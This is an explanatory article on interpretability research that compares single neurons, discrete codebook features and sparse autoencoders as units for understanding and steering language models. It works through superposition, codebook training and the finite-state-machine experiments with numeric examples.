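# Sparse discrete codes or neurons as the units for understanding and controlling neural networks

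## Neurons, superposition and sparse codes

Training a neural network adjusts a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the intermediate steps of the computation or knows at the outset what they are. Interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards, and must first choose units, the parts of the network they will read to explain it and change to test the explanation. Single neurons are the obvious choice. The main alternative is a sparse code, a long list of learned patterns of which only a few are active at a time. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) proposed the strictest version, in which each pattern is either on or off.

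Researchers look for units other than neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a month". Both the observation and the explanation depend on where the neurons are in the network.

### Where the neurons are

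A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces an activation vector for each token, which is simply a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layout as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The network turns the token into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its own output, and the running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, block $i$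 computes

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output.

The MLP first uses a matrix to expand the stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix projects the result back down to the stream's width. The neurons are the numbers in the long list after the nonlinearity and before this projection. The coordinates of the MLP's output are not neurons, although people sometimes treat them that way.

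If we rotate every vector in the residual stream in the same way and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, the network computes the same function as before, apart from a small complication in the normalisation step. Each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so the design doesn't favour any particular coordinate. The same is true of the MLP output, which feeds directly into the stream. Rotating the activations inside the MLP does change the function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

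In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the neurons' coordinates a privileged basis because the architecture encourages features to align with them. Features may still not align, but without that encouragement there is little point in asking what a single coordinate means. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis probably explains a large gap in their results. To explain how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, they needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates. A comparison that uses MLP outputs in place of neurons therefore underrates neurons.

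In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are somewhat special, although the theory predicts that they should not be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of those coordinates held extreme values in a typical layer. The extreme values disappeared when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors. Their experiments ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and largely ruled out rounding error. That left Adam, a common training algorithm, as the most likely cause, though they did not reach a firm conclusion. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes even where the architecture does not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, strengthened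 the case by showing that two transformers that are equivalent up to a rotation diverge from the first training step under Adam. However, neither result shows that a single stream coordinate represents a property of the input.

### More features than neurons

Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors reliably found in vision networks. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns little from knowing that it is active.

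The idea that a concept may be represented by a pattern across many units is much older than transformers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast it with "local" representation, which assigns one computing element to each entity. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the older idea conflates two strategies: composition, in which independent features such as colour and shape combine to describe an object, and superposition, in which features share neurons because there are more features than neurons.

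A simple example of superposition is a network that stores three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. When a feature is on, the network adds its arrow to the activation vector. The network can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, which is the kind of sum a neuron in the next layer computes before its nonlinearity.

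| Features on | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it responds to all three features and is specific to none. The second does not respond to A and distinguishes B from C only by its sign. Both coordinates are therefore polysemantic, even though each of the three underlying features has a single meaning. The example illustrates only the geometry, since a real neuron with a ReLU could not have negative activations.

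The readings along the arrows do much better. With one feature on, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. With two on, those two still have the highest readings, but each is 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the features share dimensions. It gets worse if strengths can vary. With A at full strength and B at half, the reading for B is exactly zero, as if B were off. When all three features are on at full strength, they cancel, so the vector is the same as when none are on.

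Superposition works better when features are sparse, because fewer tokens then activate several features at once. Suppose each of the three features is active on one token in twenty, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 0.7 per cent of tokens, and all three on one token in 8,000. If each feature were active on half of all tokens, two or more would be active together on half of all tokens, and superposition would be close to useless.

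In their experiments Elhage and colleagues did not place the arrows by hand. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features, $x$, through a narrower layer and rebuild it as $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the arrows. With five features, two dimensions and features that were always present, the network gave the two most important features a perpendicular direction each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU none of this happened, because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features the best arrangement is the triangle above. They also define the share of a dimension that feature $i$ occupies:

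$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is the arrow $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the triangle this comes to 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension each.

A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. How much real networks use this is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues say they do not know what carries over from their toy networks. There is some evidence that real representations add up in the way superposition requires. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. This also held for the activations in further examples, but not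 for the raw pixels. The result supports addition, but does not show that the network holds more features than dimensions.

If superposition does occur, sparsity also makes it possible to undo. In the triangle, adding the same amount to the strengths of A, B and C leaves the activation vector unchanged, so the vector's two numbers cannot in general determine all three strengths. But if an analyst knows that at least one feature is off, only one set of non-negative strengths fits any given vector. The analyst can solve for it exactly, including the strengths that the simple dot products got wrong. More generally, the mathematics of compressed sensing shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a short one when most entries of the long list are zero. In real networks the arrows are unknown, so a method has to learn the arrows and the strengths together, which is much harder.

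### Sparse is one property, discrete is another

Two kinds of learned units are designed to exploit this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. A codebook, as used by Tamkin and colleagues, replaces an activation vector with the sum of the few best-matching vectors, called codes, from its list. Both are sparse, but they differ in what information an active unit can carry.

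| Unit | How many are active on a token | Value when active |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | many (dense) | any strength (continuous) |
| SAE latent | few (sparse) | any strength (continuous) |
| Code | few (sparse) | fixed (on or off) |

Sparsity limits how many units an analyst has to consider at once, while discreteness limits what each unit can mean when it is active. A code can be discrete without being sparse. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which four on-or-off neurons label a set of coloured shapes, much as four bits label sixteen numbers. None of these neurons means "red" or "square", because only the full pattern identifies anything.

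In the triangle example, an SAE with the right three arrows could record A at half strength as 0.5. A codebook with the same three arrows would have to record A as either on or off, or use another code for "weak A". This is a loss only if the network itself uses the difference in strength.

Neither property ensures that a unit has only one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to multiple features. They explain why using an example with one on-or-off neuron and four equally likely features. Only one feature can occur at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts the right token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln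 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. This argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, and does not apply in the same way to an SAE, which learns by minimising squared error. Codebooks do train partly on the language-modelling loss, so the concern applies to them too, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their codes represent more than one feature.

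### What a sound unit should do

Researchers test units mainly through ablation and steering. Ablation sets a unit to zero, or to its average over a dataset, to see what changes. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers prefer the average. Steering changes a unit while the network is generating text, to change what it writes. Tamkin and colleagues describe a code that is active mainly around words like "candle", "matches" and "lighters". An analyst would guess that the code represents fire, then switch it on during generation and check whether the text becomes about fire.

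With these in hand, there are five things to ask of a proposed unit:

1. It responds to one thing, and the description of that thing holds up across varied text as well as on the handful of inputs that activate the unit most.
2. It is faithful, meaning that it reflects something the network computes and is not just a convenient summary of the data.
3. Together with the other units of its kind, it covers enough of the network's activations, concepts and behaviour to be worth having.
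4. It comes out the same on retraining.
5. Changing it has the effect that its description predicts.

Bricken and colleagues judge a decomposition by criteria similar to the first, third and fifth. The second and fifth are easy to confuse. For example, changing a unit might push the text towards fire by a route that the network never takes when it writes about fire unprompted. Steering would then work, but the unit would still be a poor account of the computation.

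Arora and colleagues put a number on faithfulness for a set of units, $C$. They give the network the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measure how much higher it scores "are" than "is". They then ablate every unit outside $C$ and compute

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two scores, $M$ is the intact network and $\varnothing$ is the network with all the units under study ablated. If the gap is 4 in the intact network, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only $C$ left running, faithfulness is 0.75. They also run the test in reverse, ablating $C$ and leaving the rest alone. If the gap survives that, other units can do the same job and $C$ is incomplete.

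Retraining can mean training a second dictionary on the same network, or training a second network and checking whether similar units appear there. The first can expose units that appeared only by chance in one training run, and neurons pass it automatically because they involve no dictionary. The second bears on whether features in some sense really exist. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about that, though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. There is some evidence of recurrence for neurons too, since Elhage and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons with matching roles in separately trained networks.

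## The case for building discrete codes into a network

Most proposals for a better unit leave the network as it is and look for a better way to read it, but Tamkin and colleagues change the network itself. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network readable, so they add a constraint that should, then train the network further until it works under that constraint.

Tamkin and colleagues compare networks with ordinary software. Programmers keep separate matters in separate variables, a principle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the separation of concerns, and anyone who pauses a program can list what each variable holds. Neither is possible with an activation vector, because many pieces of information share the same numbers, and those numbers are continuous, so no feature is ever completely off. They want to "refactor" the network, which in programming means reorganising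 a program without changing what it does, so that its state at each layer is a short list of active codes.

With such a list, an analyst could find out what a code means by collecting the tokens on which it is active, without choosing a threshold. Inactive codes add exactly zero, so no information can pass through weak activations that the analyst has dismissed as noise. The analyst could also study how layers work together by counting which codes tend to be active at the same time. Because the codes are learned during training, they could capture features that nobody had thought of, whereas earlier "concept bottleneck" models forced a layer to match a list of concepts that people had written beforehand.

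### Replacing an activation with codes

Let $a$ be an activation vector of length $N$. The codebook holds $C$ codes, usually 10,000, and each code $c_i$ also has length $N$. The method first computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The method then replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ codes with the highest similarity. The sum is unweighted, so a code that barely made the top $k$ counts as much as the best match.

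Take a layer two numbers wide, with $k = 2$ and four codes: $c_1 = (2, 0)$, $c_2 = (1, 1)$, $c_3 = (0, 1)$ and $c_4 = (-1, 0)$.

| Activation | Similarity to $c_1$ | to $c_2$ | to $c_3$ | to $c_4$ | Codes chosen | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.32 | −0.95 | $c_1$, $c_2$ | (3, 1) |
| (6, 2) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.32 | −0.95 | $c_1$, $c_2$ | (3, 1) |
| (2.1, 1.9) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.74 | $c_1$, $c_2$ | (3, 1) |
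| (1.9, 2.1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.74 | −0.67 | $c_2$, $c_3$ | (1, 2) |

The first activation happens to pass through unchanged. The second is twice as long but produces the same output, so later layers receive no information about the difference between the two. The last two are almost identical, but they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so their outputs are far apart. A network with codebooks therefore has to learn activations that fall on opposite sides of a boundary if and only if the difference between them matters for its task.

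Tamkin and colleagues give each attention head, one of several that run in parallel in an attention sublayer, its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before the projection into the residual stream. Each MLP gets one codebook, which acts on the MLP's output just before the network adds it to the stream. The codes therefore replace what a sublayer adds to the stream, but not the stream itself. The neurons inside the MLP keep their continuous values.

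In a network with codebooks everywhere, the residual stream holds the original token embedding plus a sum of codes, so an analyst could in principle list its whole state. This isn't possible when only the attention heads have codebooks, because the MLPs can still add arbitrary vectors to the stream. But all information from other tokens still has to pass through codes, because it arrives through attention.

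### Training the codes

Tamkin and colleagues start from a network that already works, insert the codebooks and train the whole thing further on two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(x), \text{sg}(x)\big)$$

The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which penalises the network for giving the correct next token a low probability. The second is the mean squared difference between the codebook's input $x$ and its output $\mathcal{C}(x)$. They set $\lambda$ to 1. Codes are chosen by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so without the second loss they often grew until training became unstable.

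The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which treats $x$ as a constant when computing the update. In the last row of the table, the input was (1.9, 2.1) and the output was (1, 2). The second loss moves $c_2$ and $c_3$ so that their sum comes closer to the input, but it doesn't change the input. Without the stop-gradient, training could also shrink the gap by moving the activation towards the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that preventing this was important for keeping the network's abilities.

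Gradient descent can't directly train the choice of codes. A tiny change to an activation usually leaves the chosen codes the same, so the output doesn't change and the earlier layers receive no gradient. The standard remedy comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose middle layer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. During the update, they copy the gradient from the output of the lookup to its input, as if the lookup had not happened. This "straight-through" estimate is inexact but worked well enough for them, and Tamkin and colleagues use it to train networks with up to 24 layers of codebooks.

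The VQ-VAE was also an encouraging precedent. On small photographs, it scored 4.67 bits per dimension, compared with 4.51 for a continuous autoencoder of the same design (lower is better). On speech, its codes discarded a lot of information, mostly unrelated to the content. The reconstruction kept the words but changed the waveform and the intonation.

The two methods train their codes differently. In a VQ-VAE, the codes get no gradient from the main loss and only move towards the vectors they replace. Van den Oord and colleagues add a "commitment" loss that pulls those vectors towards the codes. Tamkin and colleagues leave out the commitment loss and let the codes get gradient from the language-modelling loss. Their codes are therefore shaped both to summarise the activations they replace and to help the network predict the next token.

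Only the chosen codes receive gradients, so a code that is never chosen doesn't improve. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization*, blame straight-through training for unstable gradients and for large codebooks that go mostly unused. The codebook networks also leave most of their codes unused. In the small one described below, no codebook ended up using more than about a third of its 10,000 codes, and most used far fewer. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes made accuracy worse, so the extra codes seem to help during training even if they are unused by the end.

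### How tight the bottleneck is

Since a codebook can only pass on a choice of $k$ codes out of $C$, in no particular order, the number of bits it can transmit for each token is at most

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil$$

In the toy case there are six pairs of codes, which makes 3 bits. That is an upper limit. In two dimensions the two most similar codes are always neighbours by angle, so only four of the six pairs can ever win. Tamkin and colleagues give these figures for a codebook of 10,000:

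| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

In the larger language model that Tamkin and colleagues analyse, the bottleneck shrinks the information in each attention head's output by a factor of about 11. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook and an output of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that output takes up 1,024 bits, and the eight codes that replace it take up 91. In a summary for FAR.AI, Taufeeque's research organisation, they write that next-token accuracy usually falls by less than 5 per cent even when the bottleneck shrinks the information in an activation vector by a factor of more than 100. The table does contain such a factor, since 16,384 bits divided by 91 is 180, but that comparison assumes that eight codes from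 a single codebook replace a whole vector of 1,024 numbers.

The per-head figures are calculated from the model's sizes and do not appear in the paper. Compared with 4-bit numbers, the factor at eight codes per head is below 3. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a more accurate version with $k = 64$. Assuming the usual 10,000 codes, its limit is 555 bits per head, more than the 256 bits of the 4-bit version. They describe codebooks as much tighter than 4-bit numbers, but that isn't true of this version.

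The list of active codes is also fairly long, because 24 layers with 16 heads each and eight codes per head give 3,072 active codes for every token. Each codebook is very sparse, with less than a tenth of a per cent of its 10,000 codes active, which helps in understanding what one head is doing. But describing the state of the whole network takes all 3,072 codes. The comparison with software holds better for the small network studied first.

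### A network with known states

It is hard to tell whether a code in a language model means one thing, because nobody has a list of the features the model should have. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built a dataset whose features they knew, using a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by set rules. Theirs has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state can lead to ten others, which were chosen at random and are equally likely to come next. Each training example is a run of the machine written out digit by digit, so visiting states 18, 00 and 39 gives 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9.

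They trained transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 128 to predict the next digit. To do this well, a network must infer the machine's current state from the digits and store which ten states can follow it. They then generated sequences with the trained networks and counted how many of the transitions were valid.

| Codebooks on | $k$ | Next-token accuracy (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
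|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| attention only | 1 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| attention and MLPs | 1 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| attention and MLPs | 4 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| attention and MLPs | 16 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| attention and MLPs | 128 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Next-token accuracy hardly changes from row to row. Even a perfect model can't reliably predict which of ten equally likely states comes next, so the best possible score is low, and a model can develop many faults without lowering its score much. The share of valid transitions is more informative. A model that wrote random digits would get about 10 per cent, so the third network has learned a good deal, but more than a third of its transitions break the rules of the machine.

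Tamkin and colleagues analyse that third network, which is the easiest to interpret because each codebook has one code on at a time, so the whole network uses only twenty codes per token. The network with $k = 128$ makes almost as many valid moves as the original, but each of its codebooks adds up 128 codes at a time. Their cleanest evidence about codes therefore comes from a network that the codes have made noticeably worse.

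Some of the network's codes correspond to parts of the machine. The first MLP uses only 11 codes, which respond to individual digits. In the later MLPs, one family of codes responds to the second digit of a particular state. Code 2543 in the third MLP, for example, activates on the 0 in "40". Another family responds to a particular state followed by a particular digit. The task requires both families, because predicting the digit after "40" requires the current state, and predicting the digit after "40, 5" requires the state and the 5. The codes for whole states identify them with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, far better than the best single neurons. Other codes fit no pattern that anyone could see.

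An MLP has to distinguish 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, or 786 things in total. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the layer has only 128 neurons, and they take the result as progress on superposition. That 128 is the width of the MLP's output. If the MLP expands its input fourfold, as is usual, it has 512 neurons in the stricter sense of hidden units, which is still fewer than 786.

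A more serious difficulty is that these may not be 786 separate features. State 40 could just as well be a combination of two features, "tens digit 4" and "units digit 0", and twenty such features would cover every state. Olah's distinction between composition and superposition applies here, because a layer that combines digits may look tangled to someone searching for states. The network does need to treat each state individually at some point, since the ten successors are random and don't follow from the digits separately. But with $k$ set to 1, an MLP can pass on only one code, so it can't send the two digits as two codes. This restriction may explain part of the neat match between codes and states. Some attention codes respond to every state that starts with a given digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, which suggests that the network does use the digits separately where it can.

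### Swapping one state for another

A code that is on whenever the machine is in state 40 might not affect the network's prediction. To check, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for another state, ran the rest of the network and compared its prediction with the one it normally makes in that state. They measured the difference between the two predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical, and averaged it over 500 random pairs of states.

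Swapping the codes for whole states in the MLPs moved the prediction almost all the way to the new state. Swapping the codes for a state and a digit made the two predictions nearly identical. Changing a single MLP, or all of the attention heads, had much less effect.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the swap led the network to make the prediction appropriate to the state that the analyst had named. Some effect was expected, since the code is the only thing its MLP passes on, but the output could easily have been garbage. Swapping also avoids a weakness of ablation, because the new code is one that this codebook produces in another context. However, the result shows that no single code represents "state 40". Several MLPs hold the information, so an analyst has to change a set of codes, one from each MLP.

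### Where codes and features part ways

Each code in the earlier MLPs usually represents one state. Tamkin and colleagues found that more and more codes are shared between states in later MLPs. The last MLP uses only 247 codes to distinguish 786 things, so some codes have to represent more than one.

Two states that share a code tend to have much more similar possible next digits than two states picked at random. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the early layers work out the current state and the later ones put together a prediction, for which states with similar next digits are almost interchangeable. If so, a shared code does have a meaning, such as "the next digit is probably 2 or 7", and the analyst was wrong to expect it to name a state. The pattern also fits the argument of Bricken and colleagues that a network trained on cross-entropy will give one neuron two meanings when that lowers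 the loss, because merging two states would raise the loss a lot if their next digits were very different but raises it very little if they are similar.

This is harder to excuse in language models, because there is no list of states to check the codes against. Tamkin and colleagues say they could interpret most codes in their one-layer model, but not many of those in the 24-layer model. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, they leave open whether interpreting those codes would take more effort or better training. They suggest a larger codebook, or a $k$ that varies from token to token, but aren't sure that either would solve the problem. The fixed $k$ is a plausible cause, because a head must activate eight codes on every token, even when it has nothing to contribute.

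Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) reached a much harsher verdict in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They studied IRIS, an agent that plays a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS turns each image of the game into a set of codes from a list of 512 and learns to predict what will happen next. For each code, they used a method called Grad-CAM to find the part of the image that mattered most, cut that part out and checked whether the cut-outs for the same code resembled each other. A handful of codes picked out grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory. For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than random ones, and for some they formed several distinct clusters.

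Their measurement has weaknesses. Nine out of ten heatmaps were blank, and they measured resemblance with a network trained on photographs, whose scores may not match how a player would see a game's pixel art. The task also differs from writing language, since IRIS's codes describe images, but their explanation would still apply. Training rewards the network only for codes that together rebuild the image, not for giving the grass a code of its own. The network has also mixed in information from the whole picture by the time it picks a code.

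Tamkin and colleagues worry less about the opposite mismatch, in which several codes represent one feature. They imagine a network in which codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars, so code 1 means nothing alone. They argue that the selection rule is too simple to allow such schemes, since it just picks the codes most similar to the activation. It is not clear that this rules them out, because the layers that produce the activation are more complex than the rule and only have to point the activation between codes 1 and 2 for both to be selected.

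A network may split one concept across several codes. In a one-layer model of children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found sixteen different codes for the topic of fire. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports two codes for the word "entertainment" in film reviews. Of the tokens assigned to the first, 91 per cent come from negative reviews, and of those assigned to the second, 97 per cent come from positive ones. An analyst looking for a single "entertainment" code might conclude that the method had failed, although the codes reflect a difference in how reviewers use the word. Codes can also be active on unexpected tokens. Tamkin and colleagues describe a code for fighting that is active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at one token for use at another.

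Outside the state-machine experiment, most of the evidence that codes have clear meanings is examples that people found convincing. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes another way to build sparsity into a network, criticizes codebook features for this. The criticism is a little unfair to the state-machine experiment, which reports numbers for both precision and intervention. It seems right for the larger language model, because somebody chose the codes in the published examples for being clear.

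### When the network cannot adapt

All of these networks could adjust to their codebooks during training. Tamkin and colleagues also froze the original network and trained only the codes, which should work reasonably well if the network already used something like discrete codes. They did this once with the language-modelling loss and once with only the reconstruction loss. In a further test, they trained everything from random weights. All of these models have codebooks only on the attention heads.

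| Score (%) | Usual training | Random start | Frozen, language-modelling loss | Frozen, reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine, 4 layers (valid transitions) | 96.39 | 52.35 | 58.48 | 43.44 |
| Children's stories, 1 layer (next token) | 57.91 | 55.67 | 47.08 | 51.73 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers (next token) | 46.16 | 38.53 | 31.22 | 28.35 |

The codes work well only when the network can adapt to them. When the network is frozen, the state-machine model goes from making almost no invalid moves to making them about half the time, and the Wikipedia model loses a third or more of its accuracy.

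This does not rule out discrete structure in the original networks. Eight unweighted codes per head may be too few to describe what a head does, even if some larger discrete description would succeed. Errors also build up with depth, because each layer of a frozen network receives slightly wrong input from the layer below and never learned to correct for it. That would help explain why the one-layer model degrades least. Tamkin and colleagues also did not tune each variant thoroughly, which may be why, in the middle row, training the codes directly on next-token prediction gave worse next-token prediction than training them to copy activations.

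Training from a random start also gives poor results, which suggests that the codes depend on something the original network had already learned. The Wikipedia model may have done badly simply because it trained on roughly half a billion tokens, far less text than the original network had seen. It would probably have done badly without codebooks too. Too little training is a less convincing explanation for the state machine, which is a small task. Most likely, ordinary training finds the useful features, and the further training rearranges them into a form that a short list of codes can represent. The experiments do not measure how much of the original arrangement survives.

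Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who reads the codes is therefore interpreting a new network. They also write that their results suggest that the computation inside transformers "is or can be made" sparse along understandable features. The ablation supports "can be made" much better than "is". That may be enough for somebody choosing what to build, since they can use the codebook network instead of the original. It is much less useful to somebody who has to explain a model that other people already rely on, because they could learn every code in the codebook network and still not know whether the original reaches its answers in the same way.

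## The case for recovering sparse features from a trained network

Instead of retraining a network, researchers can record its activation vectors on a large amount of text and learn a sparse dictionary from them. The network keeps all its abilities, and researchers can discard a bad dictionary and train another. For small models, this also takes little compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained each dictionary in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

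Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic settled on this approach after their attempts to train sparsity into a network left neurons with several meanings. They also point out that the dictionary learns only from the activations, not from what the rest of the network does with them, which helps with testing. If a latent that is active on Arabic text also makes Arabic text more likely to come next, that is separate evidence that the network uses the latent. The same finding would be less surprising for a code in a codebook network, because the language-modelling loss helps shape the codes.

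### Directions and magnitudes

Sparse dictionaries rest on an assumption about how networks represent things. Each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors, and its strength is how far it pushes the vector in that direction. Bricken and colleagues write this as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and is never negative, and $b$ is a constant offset. A direction doesn't have to line up with any neuron.

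Klindt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vision network. Subtracting its activation vector for a ball from its vector for a pink ball should leave the direction for "pink". Adding that direction to the vector for an elephant gives roughly the vector for a pink elephant. If features always add up like this, the claim about strength nearly follows, because adding a feature to itself has to double its contribution. They also argue from theory that such directions should exist, because a network trained to classify its inputs should represent the underlying variables linearly. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that the network's representation preserves all of those variables, which real training can only approximate.

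Older evidence comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and others, who asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. The groups came from individual coordinates of the vectors. People were right 57 per cent of the time with the original coordinates and 71 per cent after sparse coding.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

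An SAE first turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of latent strengths, $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, measures how strongly one latent should be active, and the corresponding column of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is that latent's direction. The $b$ terms are learned offsets.

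Suppose the SAE has already learned the three arrows from the superposition example, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has no offsets.

| Features on | Activation | Encoder, before ReLU | Latent strengths | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| A at half strength | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

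The SAE gets the first two rows exactly right. In the last row it picks the right latents, but interference leaves each at half its correct strength. A slower method that solved for each activation separately would get the correct values, 1 and 1. With these three arrows, no choice of encoder weights and offsets gets every combination right.

Bricken and colleagues see the encoder's weakness as partly an advantage. The network's own MLPs also apply a matrix and then a simple nonlinearity to their inputs, so a much more powerful solver might find features that the network can't use. Later researchers have still tried to make the encoder more accurate. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a more accurate encoder doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right features.

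So far nothing makes the strengths sparse. The early method was to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the latents. The penalty also lowers the strength of latents that should be active. If the true strength is 1 and only one latent is involved, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE learns a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

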